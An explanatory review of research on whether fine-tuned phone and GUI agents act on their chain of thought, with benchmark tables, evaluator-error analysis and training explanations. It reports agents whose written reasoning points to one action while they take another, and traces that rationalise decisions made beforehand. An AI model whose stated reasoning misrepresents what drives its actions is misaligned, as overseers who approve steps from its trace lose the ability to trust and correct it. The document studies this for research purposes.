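# Reasoning faithfulness in fine-tuned agents: when learned action shortcuts override the chain of thought

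## What would it mean for an agent to act on its reasoning?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as tapping a phone screen, calling a software tool, steering a car or moving a robot arm. Many agents write a short passage of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before each action. Developers value the trace partly because it often makes the actions more accurate, and partly because it seems to show users why the agent is about to do something. But the trace explains the action only if the action comes from the reasoning. An agent that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on recordings of correct actions, can learn to predict the correct action directly from its input. It still writes a trace, but the action doesn't come from it.

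### One step of a phone agent

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a step in which a phone agent called UI-TARS-1.5-7B was told to check the best-rated table lamp on Crate and Barrel, a furniture retailer. The screenshot it received showed a pop-up offering a 10% discount. The agent wrote that the pop-up would get in the way of browsing and that it would close the pop-up with the button in the upper right corner. It then output a tap at the coordinates (864, 488). The reference answer was a tap at (596, 56), so the step counted as an error. The phone carries out only the tap, so the agent's written reasoning affects what the phone does only if it influenced the coordinates.

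Let x stand for everything the agent receives at a step: the instruction, the screenshot and, for some agents, a record of earlier steps. Let c be the trace and a the action. The model generates c first and a second, so the probability of the pair splits in two:

p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any model regardless of its internal computation. The last factor is important because it conditions on both x and c. When the model produces the coordinates, its input still includes the screenshot and instruction as well as the trace it has just written.

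Agents can fall anywhere between two extremes. At one, p(a | x, c) is the same whatever the trace c contains. At the other, x affects the action only through c. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) draws such cases as causal graphs. In a "causal chain", the instruction determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. In a "common cause" graph, the instruction produces both, with no link between them. Language models that generate text from left to right generally have the fully connected graph, with arrows from the instruction to both the reasoning and the answer, and from the reasoning to the answer. An action shortcut is the direct arrow from instruction to answer, when training has made it strong enough to determine the action without the trace. The paper also notes that a "common cause" model is hard to recognise from its output until the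 reasoning and the answer visibly disagree.

An agent can also skip the trace. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) treats this as a separate mode, in which the model draws the action from the context alone. The result is the prompt action, which is what the model does when it has to answer without reasoning first. If the prompt action matches the usual action, the model didn't need the trace to reach it, though it may still have used the trace when it had one.

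### Training by imitation and by reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce recorded examples token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position the model receives the input and the recorded text so far, and training raises the probability of the recorded next token. For a recorded trace c* and action a*, the quantity that training reduces is

−log p(c* | x) − log p(a* | x, c*)

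This expression does not depend on how the model arrives at a*. The model can use the recorded trace, the screenshot, or both.

AgentCPM-GUI, a phone agent with 8 billion parameters, is a typical case. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025, *AgentCPM-GUI*) had people complete tasks on physical Android phones and logged 55,000 task runs, or about 470,000 steps. For 24,000 of the runs, they had the language model GPT-4o write the reasoning. The training text puts this reasoning before each action, but a person had chosen the action without it.

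In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own attempts, and a reward function scores each one. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to an output in the wrong format, 0 to a well-formed but incorrect action and 1 to a correct one. A tap was correct if it landed inside the box around the right screen element. The content of the thought did not affect the reward.

Their RL method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which many of the agents discussed later also use. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO does without the separate learned estimate of value that older methods need, and instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same input. The model produces a group of N attempts with rewards r₁ to r_N, and attempt i receives the advantage

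Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one screen, with two hits and six well-formed misses. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each hit gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. Training then makes both successful outputs more likely, including their thoughts. If one of those thoughts pointed to a different button, it is reinforced as much as the sound one. Over many screens, RL could still favour good reasoning if it leads to more hits. But if the agent hits the target regardless of what it wrote, the reward does not favour good reasoning over bad.

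### Functional, consistent and faithful reasoning

Reasoning can improve an agent's performance even if the agent doesn't act on it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. A third property is consistency, which means that the agent does what its reasoning trace implies.

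In question answering, a model's answers can depend heavily on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves their accuracy. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, while on three sets of mostly school-level science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, ranked second to AQuA in how much the answers depended on the reasoning, but the reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point. Foutter and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the reasoning helps the model but misrepresents how it reached its decision.

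Consistency is hard to judge because a trace is prose and an action is a command, so someone has to decide which action the text implies and how strictly to compare the two. In another step from Dong and colleagues, a user wanted news podcasts in the New York Times app. The agent wrote that it was in the health section and should click the back button in the top left corner. It then pressed the phone's own Back key, which was the reference action. Dong and colleagues scored the action as correct and the reasoning as wrong, though many readers would probably accept the two as consistent.

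#### A definition by intervention

For faithfulness, Foutter and colleagues use a definition from causal inference. Their agents plan a car's path, and the trace has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification for the move, and a short label for the manoeuvre, such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". A policy (the rule, here a trained model, that maps inputs to actions) is "mechanistically faithful" if these parts carry the causal influence that leads to the action. For a trace with only one part, their condition reduces to

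p(a | do(c = c′), x) = p(a | c′)

The expression do(c = c′) means that an experimenter replaces the model's trace with c′. The left side gives the actions that follow in situation x. The right side omits x, so the new text alone must determine the action. If the trace has several parts, the model regenerates everything after the overwritten part, and the action must follow from the last part. For example, if someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the planned path must turn right, whatever the camera image shows.

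Overwriting the reasoning trace is essential because, in ordinary driving, the words "turn right" and right turns occur together, and a junction could have caused both. An experiment can separate the influence of the words from that of the picture only if the new trace doesn't fit the scene.

Foutter and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree that blocks the lane. If the tree is the agent's real reason for changing lanes, the agent should stay in its lane once the tree is gone. This requirement is sensible, but an agent with an action shortcut could also meet it, because it would also see an empty road. It is more telling to leave the tree in place and edit the chain of thought.

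Taken literally, the definition is very strict. It assumes that each stage of the trace sums up everything relevant that came before, which Foutter and colleagues themselves call a strong assumption. A phone agent can hardly satisfy this. Dong and colleagues note that the agent needs the screenshot to turn a thought such as "click the confirm button" into a tap, because the text contains no coordinates. "Turn right" likewise leaves out the shape of the road. A more workable standard is that the trace determines *what* to do, while the input may supply *where* and *how*. By that standard, an agent is faithful if changing the trace from "confirm" to "cancel" moves the tap to the cancel button.

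#### Why a matching trace is not enough

Checking whether a trace and an action agree is much easier than intervening. Foutter and colleagues work out how such agreement relates to mechanistic faithfulness. They pick five pairs of items, such as the scene and its description, or the manoeuvre label and the path, and let R equal 1 if a pair is consistent and 0 if not. F is the product of the five values, so it equals 1 only if every pair is consistent. Their proposition is that, given a perfect judge of consistency, a mechanistically faithful policy has an expected F of 1. This is because if each stage arises only from the one before it, every later stage should be traceable to the earlier ones.

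Consistency between the trace and the action is necessary for faithfulness in this sense, but not sufficient. A policy can produce a trace that is consistent with its action but compute the action without using the text, in which case the trace is a rationalisation.

The claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness also requires an assumption beyond the interventional definition. Suppose an agent turns left whenever its trace reads "turn right", and right whenever it reads "turn left". It passes the overwriting test as the formula states it, because its text completely controls its path, but it is never consistent. The proof sketch excludes this agent by assuming that each stage follows from the *meaning* of the previous one. That assumption is fair for most purposes, and under it a mismatch between trace and action counts against faithfulness, though a match doesn't settle the question.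 Dong and colleagues developed consistency checks of this kind for phone agents, comparing the trace and the executed action separately with a reference action.

### An agent that decides first

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions that come before the reasoning. They studied two general reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. A linear classifier predicted the decision from the models' internal activations, recorded before the first word of reasoning. Its AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks.

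The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while a push in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, Qwen3-4B responded that it had no way to play music. After the push, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. The trace and the action match, so the step passes a consistency check, even though the experimenters' push caused the tool call and the trace doesn't mention it.

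The trace may still have affected the action. The push continued while the model was writing, so it may have changed the action by first changing the reasoning. One result suggests this, since Qwen3-4B was easier to push when it reasoned than when it answered directly (62% against 29% for the strongest push towards a tool call on one benchmark). The experiment shows that a model can lean towards an action before it reasons, and that its reasoning often matches that leaning. Testing whether the action also depends on the written reasoning would require editing that reasoning.

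Not all agents decide at the start. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents chose among four actions, and the action they eventually took had an average probability of 0.34 before any reasoning, slightly above the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Their preferred action changed six times on average before they settled. A substantial part of the reasoning came after they had settled, and words related to checking were almost four times as frequent in that part as before it. A single trace can therefore contain both real deliberation and later text that no longer affects the outcome.

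### From answers to actions

Concern about unfaithful reasoning began with question answering. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models could rely on hidden cues in a prompt without mentioning them in their explanations, and Lanham and colleagues ran their truncation tests the same year. Both groups altered the prompts or the reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, later found the problem in ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 0.04% of question pairs for the best model and about 13% for the worst.

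A reader misled by a chatbot's bad explanation can still check the answer before acting on it, but an agent's output is itself an action, such as a tap that buys an item or sends a message. Often the only safeguard is a person who approves the step, and that person may rely on the agent's stated reason. Dong and colleagues warn that users who trust a plausible trace could unknowingly authorise harmful actions and lose money as a result.

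Evidence on how people supervise agents makes this a realistic concern. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers trusted a coding agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, and checked the plan instead of reviewing the code, which was harder. In three user studies of a computer-operating agent, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who saw a list of the agent's steps with summaries missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that constant requests for approval wear people down, and suggests that a tired overseer may accept any rationale that reads fluently. None of these studies tested what people do when an agent's trace points to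 one action and the agent takes another, but a developer who reads the plan instead of the code would have little chance of noticing the mismatch.

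## How often do fine-tuned phone agents act correctly while their reasoning points elsewhere?

Dong and colleagues tested six phone agents on three benchmarks. Depending on the agent and benchmark, 2% to 11% of steps combined a correct action with a trace that implied a different one. The opposite failure, in which the trace implies the correct action but the agent does something else, was usually more common. An automatic evaluator identified the action each trace implied, and its labels differed from human readers' labels often enough to leave the exact percentages uncertain.

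### Two scores for each step

The benchmarks contain recorded phone tasks. At each step the agent receives the instruction and the recorded screenshot, and its action counts as correct if it matches the recorded action, called the reference action. Dong and colleagues used 4,724 steps from AITZ and 10,161 from AndroidControl, which both cover English-language apps, and 4,516 from CAGUI, which covers Chinese ones. They tested AgentCPM-GUI-8B, three 7-billion-parameter versions of UI-TARS, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of GUI-Owl.

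Evaluations of phone agents usually report execution accuracy, or Exact Match (EM). Dong and colleagues added a score for the reasoning, which they call Ground-Truth Alignment (GTA). An evaluator model reads the trace and outputs the action that the trace implies, and a script compares this action with the reference. For step n, let eₙ be 1 if the executed action matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Let gₙ be 1 if the implied action matches and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over all steps gives four numbers:

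EM = mean of eₙ

GTA = mean of gₙ

Execution gap (EG) = mean of gₙ(1 − eₙ)

Reasoning gap (RG) = mean of eₙ(1 − gₙ)

A match requires the right type of action and the right details, with some tolerance for where a tap lands. In one published example, a tap at (1259, 414) counted as a match for (1262, 464).

Every step falls into one of four quadrants. These are the results for AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ, where EM was 76.29% and GTA was 70.43%:

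| | Trace implies the reference action | Trace implies another action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | Both right: 66.9% | Reasoning gap: 9.4% |
| Wrong action | Execution gap: 3.5% | Both wrong: 20.2% |

The top row adds up to EM and the left column adds up to GTA. Both sums include the steps where everything was right, so subtracting one from the other leaves

EM − GTA = RG − EG

For AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ, both sides come to about 5.9 percentage points. So when execution accuracy exceeds reasoning accuracy, the reasoning gap is larger than the execution gap. But the difference between the two accuracies doesn't show how large either gap is. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had almost equal scores on AndroidControl (EM 76.10%, GTA 76.22%), but each gap was above 5%.

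A reasoning gap of 9.38% is about 443 of the 4,724 steps. AITZ tasks take 7.5 steps on average, so if gaps occurred independently at each step, about half of all tasks would contain at least one.

The two gaps also miss some mismatches. If the trace implies a tap on "search", the agent taps "menu", and the reference is a tap on "cart", the step falls in the "both wrong" quadrant, as do steps where the agent followed its trace to a wrong action. For AgentCPM-GUI on AITZ, the measured mismatches add up to 12.9% of steps, but the true share could be anywhere from 12.9% to 33.1%, depending on how many "both wrong" steps contain a mismatch.

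### Six agents on three benchmarks

Each cell below gives the reasoning gap first and the execution gap second, as percentages of all steps.

| Agent | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 9.38 / 3.51 | 8.13 / 2.28 | 3.41 / 8.68 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 9.44 / 7.73 | 2.57 / 9.08 | 2.45 / 9.18 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 10.57 / 8.48 | 2.44 / 10.35 | 2.85 / 9.15 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 4.69 / 11.85 | 2.06 / 15.32 | 5.41 / 5.53 |
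| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.12 / 10.29 | 2.88 / 21.75 | 4.74 / 12.31 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 5.76 / 12.19 | 2.64 / 18.29 | 6.18 / 10.43 |

GTA exceeds EM in 14 of the 18 pairs of agent and benchmark. The median reasoning gap is 4.7%, and the median execution gap is about twice that. Dong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck for these agents is turning a correct thought into a correct command. The most extreme case is GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI. Its traces implied the right action on 80% of steps, but it executed the right action on only 61%.

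In the other four pairs, the agents executed better than they reasoned:

| Agent and benchmark | EM | GTA | RG | EG | RG as a share of correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, AITZ | 76.29 | 70.43 | 9.38 | 3.51 | 12.3 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, CAGUI | 91.21 | 85.35 | 8.13 | 2.28 | 8.9 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT, AITZ | 66.69 | 64.98 | 9.44 | 7.73 | 14.2 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO, AITZ | 65.95 | 63.86 | 10.57 | 8.48 | 16.0 |

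The last column is probably the most useful for someone supervising an agent. When UI-TARS-7B-DPO took the correct action on AITZ, its stated reasoning pointed to a different action about one time in six.

The EM figures for these four pairs are solid, and more certain than the GTA figures. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, ran the same agents on the same benchmarks with their own software, and all four scores came within 0.7 points of those in the table. Agreement was worse on AndroidControl, where UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 69% in their evaluation and 76% in Dong and colleagues'. Qu and colleagues left out steps that open an app, which may explain part of the difference.

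### Can the evaluator produce the gap by itself?

The evaluator is AgentCPM-GUI itself, which receives the trace and the screenshot and outputs an action. To check it, Dong and colleagues drew 200 steps from each benchmark, had people label whether the traces of three agents implied the reference action, and kept only the steps on which the annotators fully agreed. That left 135 to 180 steps per agent and benchmark. The evaluator agreed with the human labels on 77% to 94% of them. Agreement was highest on AndroidControl and lowest for AgentCPM-GUI's traces on AITZ, one of the four agent-benchmark pairs where execution scored higher than reasoning.

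Suppose that AgentCPM-GUI's trace was right on every AITZ step that it executed correctly, so that the true reasoning gap was zero. The evaluator would still report a gap of 9.38% if it wrongly rejected

9.38 / 76.29 = 12.3%

of those traces. Its overall error rate for this agent and benchmark was 22.6% (36 of 159 steps). Dong and colleagues give no breakdown of these errors into sound traces that the evaluator rejected and unsound traces that it accepted, so the possibility that errors produced the entire gap remains open. The same calculation gives 8.9% for AgentCPM-GUI on CAGUI, where the overall error rate was 17.2%. For the two UI-TARS agents the thresholds are 14.2% and 16.0%, but the human check covered only their sibling UI-TARS-1.5-7B, for which the evaluator erred on 13.1% of AITZ steps.

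The evaluator could plausibly reject good traces in this way, because to score a trace as correct it has to find the right spot on the screen as well as understand the text. When Zhang and colleagues tested AgentCPM-GUI as an agent on AITZ, it chose the right type of action on 85.7% of steps, but got both the type and the details right on only 76.4%. If it misplaces taps at a similar rate when it acts as evaluator, some good traces will count as bad reasoning.

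Evaluator error can't explain all the mismatches, however. Suppose the evaluator was wrong about 22.6% of all AITZ steps, the rate found in the sample. It placed only 12.9% of steps in either gap, so even if it was wrong about all of those, it was also wrong about another 9.7% that it had labeled "both right" or "both wrong". Correcting those labels would create new gaps, because a "both right" step with an unsound trace is a reasoning gap and a "both wrong" step with a sound trace is an execution gap. The true total of the two gaps would therefore be at least 9.7%. The sample of 159 steps puts a margin of about 6.5 points on either side of this estimate, which doesn't show which gap is larger.

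Comparing agents on the same benchmark also gives the finding some support. On AITZ, the evaluator reported a reasoning gap on 8.0% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's correct actions, and on 8.4% and 9.7% for the two GUI-Owl agents. If the evaluator wrongly rejected traces at the same rate for every agent, that rate couldn't be much above 8%, and roughly 4 to 8 points of the larger gaps would be real. But the rate may well vary, since the evaluator's judgments matched people's on 87% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's AITZ traces and only 77% of AgentCPM-GUI's. UI-TARS is prompted to end each thought with a one-sentence summary of its next action and the target, which probably makes its traces easier to interpret.

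#### Help from the screenshot

The evaluator can also count a vague or wrong trace as correct reasoning, because it receives the screenshot and may infer the right action from the screen instead. This hides a reasoning gap if the agent acted correctly and creates a false execution gap if it didn't.

This may have happened on CAGUI, where AgentCPM-GUI gets 91% of actions right as an agent. When it evaluated the other five agents there, it gave them reasoning scores between 78% and 82%, although their execution accuracy ranged from 61% to 71%. The five may reason about equally well about Chinese apps and differ in how precisely they tap. But a capable evaluator that filled in the right action would produce the same pattern, and it would also make GTA exceed EM more often than it should. A test would be to give the evaluator an empty trace, or a trace from a different step, and count how often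 it still outputs the reference action.

When AgentCPM-GUI evaluated its own traces on AITZ, about 443 steps showed a reasoning gap. On each of these steps, the model chose the reference action as the agent but a different action as the evaluator, given the same trace and screenshot. Either the different prompts led it to different answers or chance played a part. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the model responds to different prompts, rather than a contradiction that a human reader would notice.

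#### What counts as a contradiction

In Dong and colleagues' published example of a reasoning gap, the New York Times step, the agent planned to click a back button but pressed the phone's Back key. The two actions fail the strict comparison because a tap and a key press are different types of action, although either would normally take the user back a page.

This kind of confusion could affect AITZ more than the other benchmarks. Presses of the Back, Home and Enter keys make up 8.1% of its reference actions, compared with 3.7% in AndroidControl and none in CAGUI. Four of the six agents also have their largest reasoning gap on AITZ. Key presses can't fully explain the gaps, because AgentCPM-GUI also has a gap of 8.1% on CAGUI. For the same confusion to cause that gap, the evaluator would have to make the reverse mistake and read a planned tap on an on-screen arrow as a press of the Back key.

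Later work on agents that operate a graphical user interface (GUI) handles such cases differently. *HalluClear* (2026), a study of hallucinations in GUI agents, counts a mismatch between thinking and action only if the action does not follow from the conclusion of the trace. By that standard the back-button step would probably pass. *HalluClear* also counts an easily missed case, in which the agent writes one set of coordinates in its reasoning and outputs another. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, score agreement on a scale instead of as a yes or no, and give a neutral score to thoughts that are too vague to imply any action. GTA has no neutral category, so a vague thought counts as right or wrong depending on how the evaluator interprets it.

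GTA also reduces a whole trace to one action, so it can't distinguish an agent that ignores its own conclusion from one whose conclusion doesn't follow from its reasoning. The distinction matters because *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, a study of poker-playing agents, found that the step from reasoning to conclusion and the step from conclusion to action behave in opposite ways.

### A second measurement, with three judges

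Qu and colleagues compared the trace directly with the executed action, without using the reference action. The agent was GUI-Owl-7B, and the judges were three larger models: GUI-Owl-32B, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and UI-Venus-Navi-72B. Each judge generated an action from the trace 32 times, and its most frequent answer became its vote. The researchers counted a step as inconsistent if the judges' consensus differed from GUI-Owl-7B's action. This method also catches mismatches on steps where the trace and the action are both wrong.

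The results cover 10,000 steps:

| | Consistent | Inconsistent | Share inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | 5,531 | 456 | 7.6% |
| Wrong action | 1,976 | 2,037 | 50.8% |

The 456 steps with a correct action and an inconsistent trace are reasoning gaps by Dong and colleagues' definition, and they make up 4.6% of the total. Dong and colleagues found 5.1%, 2.9% and 4.7% for the same agent, GUI-Owl-7B, on their three benchmarks, so two groups using different judges got similar figures. However, GUI-Owl-7B's execution accuracy did not exceed its reasoning accuracy, so this agreement doesn't confirm the larger gaps of AgentCPM-GUI and UI-TARS.

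The judges make mistakes too. Qu and colleagues tested them on 648 hand-picked steps, half of them consistent and half inconsistent, and report a true positive rate of 84.3% and a true negative rate of 95.4%. If "positive" means consistent, as seems natural for a test of consistency, the judges wrongly flag 15.7% of consistent steps and catch 95.4% of inconsistent ones. Let m be the true share of mismatches in some set of steps. The share that the judges flag is then

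0.954m + 0.157(1 − m)

The judges flagged 50.8% of wrong actions, which gives an estimated mismatch rate of m = 44%. They flagged 7.6% of correct actions, less than the 15.7% they would be expected to flag by mistake if there were no mismatches. The hand-picked steps must therefore have been harder than ordinary ones, and all 456 reasoning gaps could in principle be false alarms. If "positive" instead means inconsistent, the judges wrongly flag only 4.6% of consistent steps, and the estimated mismatch rates become 58% for wrong actions and about 4% for correct ones.

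Either way, mismatches are far more common when the agent fails. GUI-Owl-7B took the correct action on 74% of consistent steps and 18% of inconsistent ones. So when an agent departs from its reasoning, it is usually making a mistake and only occasionally doing better than its reasoning would suggest. Few of these mistakes involve missing the target by only a few pixels. Among 108 inconsistent steps that Qu and colleagues examined, 66 involved the wrong type of action, such as a scroll where the trace implied a tap, and 40 involved the right type of action on the wrong target.

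#### Whether the trace matters to these agents

A reasoning gap could arise because the agent's actions depend little on its trace, and some results suggest that phone agents don't need one. Qu and colleagues tested GUI-Owl-7B with and without reasoning. Its accuracy was 60.3% with reasoning and 63.3% without on AITZ, 60.3% and 59.4% on CAGUI, and 72.0% and 72.7% on AndroidControl. So the model can choose an action from the screen and instruction alone about as well as it can after writing a thought. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?* (2026) compared six pairs of models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning generally improved performance only marginally and sometimes made it worse.

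The trace can still affect the model's actions when accuracy is equal. In the same comparison, the reasoning and non-reasoning models failed on different tasks, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Qu and colleagues sampled each model's action 512 times at the same step and found that the actions varied more when the model wrote a fresh trace each time than when it answered directly. When they held one trace fixed and sampled only the action, most of the variation disappeared. Because the screen and the instruction stayed the same, the extra variation must have come from differences between the traces.

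This is evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut explanation, in which the agent's written reasoning never affects its actions. A more plausible version is that the direct route from input to action overrides the reasoning on some steps, particularly familiar ones. Qu and colleagues' data partly fit this version. Reasoning helped on steps where the model was unreliable without it, but hurt on steps where the model already chose the right action consistently.

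### Larger models

Dong and colleagues also tested UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl. They report that execution and reasoning accuracy rose with size and both gaps fell steadily, but that even the 72B models had an execution gap above 10%.

These statements don't fit the results table in the same paper, which gives the 7B models execution gaps of 9.18% (UI-TARS-7B-SFT) and 9.15% (UI-TARS-7B-DPO) on AndroidControl. If the gap falls as models grow, the 72B models must be below about 9.2%, and if they are above 10%, the gap grew between 7B and 72B. The two sets of numbers may come from different runs or settings, but the paper doesn't reconcile them.

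The text and table also conflict, to a lesser extent, over the training method. According to the text, models trained with DPO (direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer better outputs over worse ones) were slightly better aligned than SFT models of the same size. In the table, however, the 7B SFT model has higher execution accuracy (74.7% against 73.9%), higher reasoning accuracy (81.4% against 80.2%) and a smaller reasoning gap. The DPO model does better only on the execution gap, by 0.03 points.

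No corrected version of the paper seems to have replaced the original. Hu and colleagues' May 2026 follow-up, which Dong co-authored, still cites the October 2025 preprint. Independent evidence supports one part of the claim, that execution improves with model size. In Qu and colleagues' evaluation on AndroidControl, accuracy rose from 78.0% for the 7B SFT model to 79.4% for the 72B one, and from 73.4% to 78.1% for the DPO models. It is much less certain that larger models also act on their reasoning more often.

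### Did supervised fine-tuning cause the larger gaps?

Dong and colleagues attribute the cases where agents acted correctly but their reasoning pointed to a different action to shortcuts learned during SFT. They argue that AITZ worsens the problem because its reasoning traces are long and sometimes inconsistent, so a model trained on them learns the actions and disregards the text. They attribute AgentCPM-GUI's cases on CAGUI to its training on Chinese apps.

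The explanation is reasonable, since supervised training rewards the model for predicting the recorded action, whether or not it used the trace. But Dong and colleagues did not run a training experiment to test it. They compared finished models that differ in many ways, including base model, data, prompts and how much of the task history they receive.

#### Which benchmarks the agents trained on

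If training on a benchmark's data creates shortcuts, agents should have large reasoning gaps on benchmarks they trained on and small gaps on others. The published accounts of two of the agents allow a rough test of this.

Zhang and colleagues trained AgentCPM-GUI on data related to all three benchmarks. They added examples with written thoughts from AITZ and AndroidControl to their own Chinese recordings, and set aside a subset of those recordings, CAGUI, for public evaluation. *UI-TARS* (2025) lists AITZ and AndroidControl among its training sources, but not CAGUI, which came out several months later.

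The prediction holds for AITZ, where both agents trained on the data and have reasoning gaps above 9%. It also holds for CAGUI, where AgentCPM-GUI has a gap of 8.1% and the two UI-TARS agents, which hadn't trained on it, have gaps of about 2.5%. It fails for AndroidControl. All three agents trained on its data, but their gaps are only 2.5% to 3.4%, smaller than those of the other three agents in the study.

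So training on a benchmark isn't enough to produce a large reasoning gap on it. The difference could come from AITZ's traces, which Dong and colleagues describe as long and inconsistent, or from the evaluator, which agreed with human readers better on AndroidControl than on AITZ for all three agents checked. Deciding between these explanations would require retraining an agent on AITZ's actions with cleaner traces.

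AgentCPM-GUI's results on a different set of Chinese apps suggest that it did learn something specific to its own data. Qu and colleagues tested it on HyperTrack, a benchmark that covers more than 650 Chinese apps, compared with 22 in CAGUI. AgentCPM-GUI's accuracy fell from 91.3% on CAGUI to 54.3% on HyperTrack. UI-TARS-7B-SFT scored 70.6% on CAGUI and 75.4% on HyperTrack, so HyperTrack isn't simply harder. AgentCPM-GUI still chose the right type of action on 83% of HyperTrack steps, so most of its errors were in details such as where to tap. We would expect this from an agent that has learned where things are on familiar screens. It doesn't show that the agent ignores its trace on those screens, because such knowledge would also help an agent that follows its reasoning.

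#### Training after the supervised stage

The AgentCPM-GUI model that Dong and colleagues tested had been trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, as well as SFT, so it is harder to attribute the pattern to SFT. Zhang and colleagues report that its accuracy on AITZ rose from 61.1% before GRPO to 76.4% after. Dong and colleagues later measured the accuracy of its reasoning traces at 70.4%. If the traces were already that accurate before GRPO, the model's execution accuracy was then about nine points below its reasoning accuracy. In that case, the pattern would have appeared only during reinforcement learning, where the reward did not depend on the content of the traces. If the earlier traces were less accurate, the pattern could be older.

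On CAGUI, GRPO barely changed accuracy, which went from 91.5% to 91.3%. The supervised stage had already taught the agent to act correctly there, so Dong and colleagues' explanation is more convincing for CAGUI than for AITZ.

UI-TARS offers a cleaner comparison because the SFT model is available without the later DPO stage. For DPO, the developers had annotators correct the agent's mistaken steps, then trained the model to prefer the corrected actions. On AITZ, the SFT model's reasoning gap was 1.7 points larger than its execution gap, and DPO widened the difference to 2.1 points. The SFT result is the best evidence that supervised training is enough to produce the pattern. But 1.7 points is about 80 steps out of 4,724, and a modest bias in the evaluator could reverse the difference.

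#### Where the training thoughts came from

Training also gave both agents practice in choosing actions without reasoning. More than half of Zhang and colleagues' Chinese recordings had no written thoughts, and the training format marked the thought as optional for these. UI-TARS was trained on versions of its recordings both with and without added thoughts.

*UI-TARS* produced many of the thoughts by showing a model the correct action and asking it to write the reasoning that led there. The paper acknowledges that such a thought may fit the action on the surface "without establishing a true causal relationship". To address this, it had an early version of the agent generate several pairs of thought and action without seeing the correct action, and kept a pair if the action was right. This prevents the agent from writing a thought to justify an answer it was given, but doesn't ensure that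 the thought produced the action. An agent using a shortcut would also get the action right, and the filter would keep its thought too.

#### Two kinds of shortcut

Hu and colleagues use the word "shortcut" for a different failure, in which the agent relies on memorised habits and ignores the screen. They altered the screenshot or the instruction so that the recorded action no longer made sense and the right response was to go back, clear an obstruction or stop. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a general model, got 60.4% of ordinary steps right but only 13.9% of altered ones. GUI-Owl-7B got 41.8% of ordinary steps and 12.1% of altered ones right. UI-TARS-1.5-7B showed no such drop, scoring about 27% on both.

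An agent with this problem can still act consistently with its reasoning if it writes that it will tap a button that is no longer there and then taps where it used to be. An agent with the kind of shortcut that Dong and colleagues describe may read the screen well, which may be why it acts correctly when its reasoning is wrong. A drop in performance on altered screens is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent's actions depend on its trace.

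The most direct test of the SFT explanation would be to score one agent's reasoning traces before and after each stage of training. Zhang and colleagues published AgentCPM-GUI's execution accuracy at both stages, but Dong and colleagues scored only the final model's reasoning.

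## Why can supervised fine-tuning teach actions that bypass the reasoning?

A theoretical argument supports Dong and colleagues' view that agents learn action shortcuts in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning teaches a model to base its action on whatever best predicts the recorded action, and on many steps that is the screen rather than the reasoning trace. However, the argument holds only under certain conditions, and developers sometimes produce training traces in ways that undermine those conditions.

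### What lowers the loss

The supervised loss for one recorded step is the sum of a trace term, −log p(c* | x), and an action term, −log p(a* | x, c*), where x is the input, c* is the recorded trace, and a* is the recorded action. Neither term depends on whether the model used the trace to predict the action.

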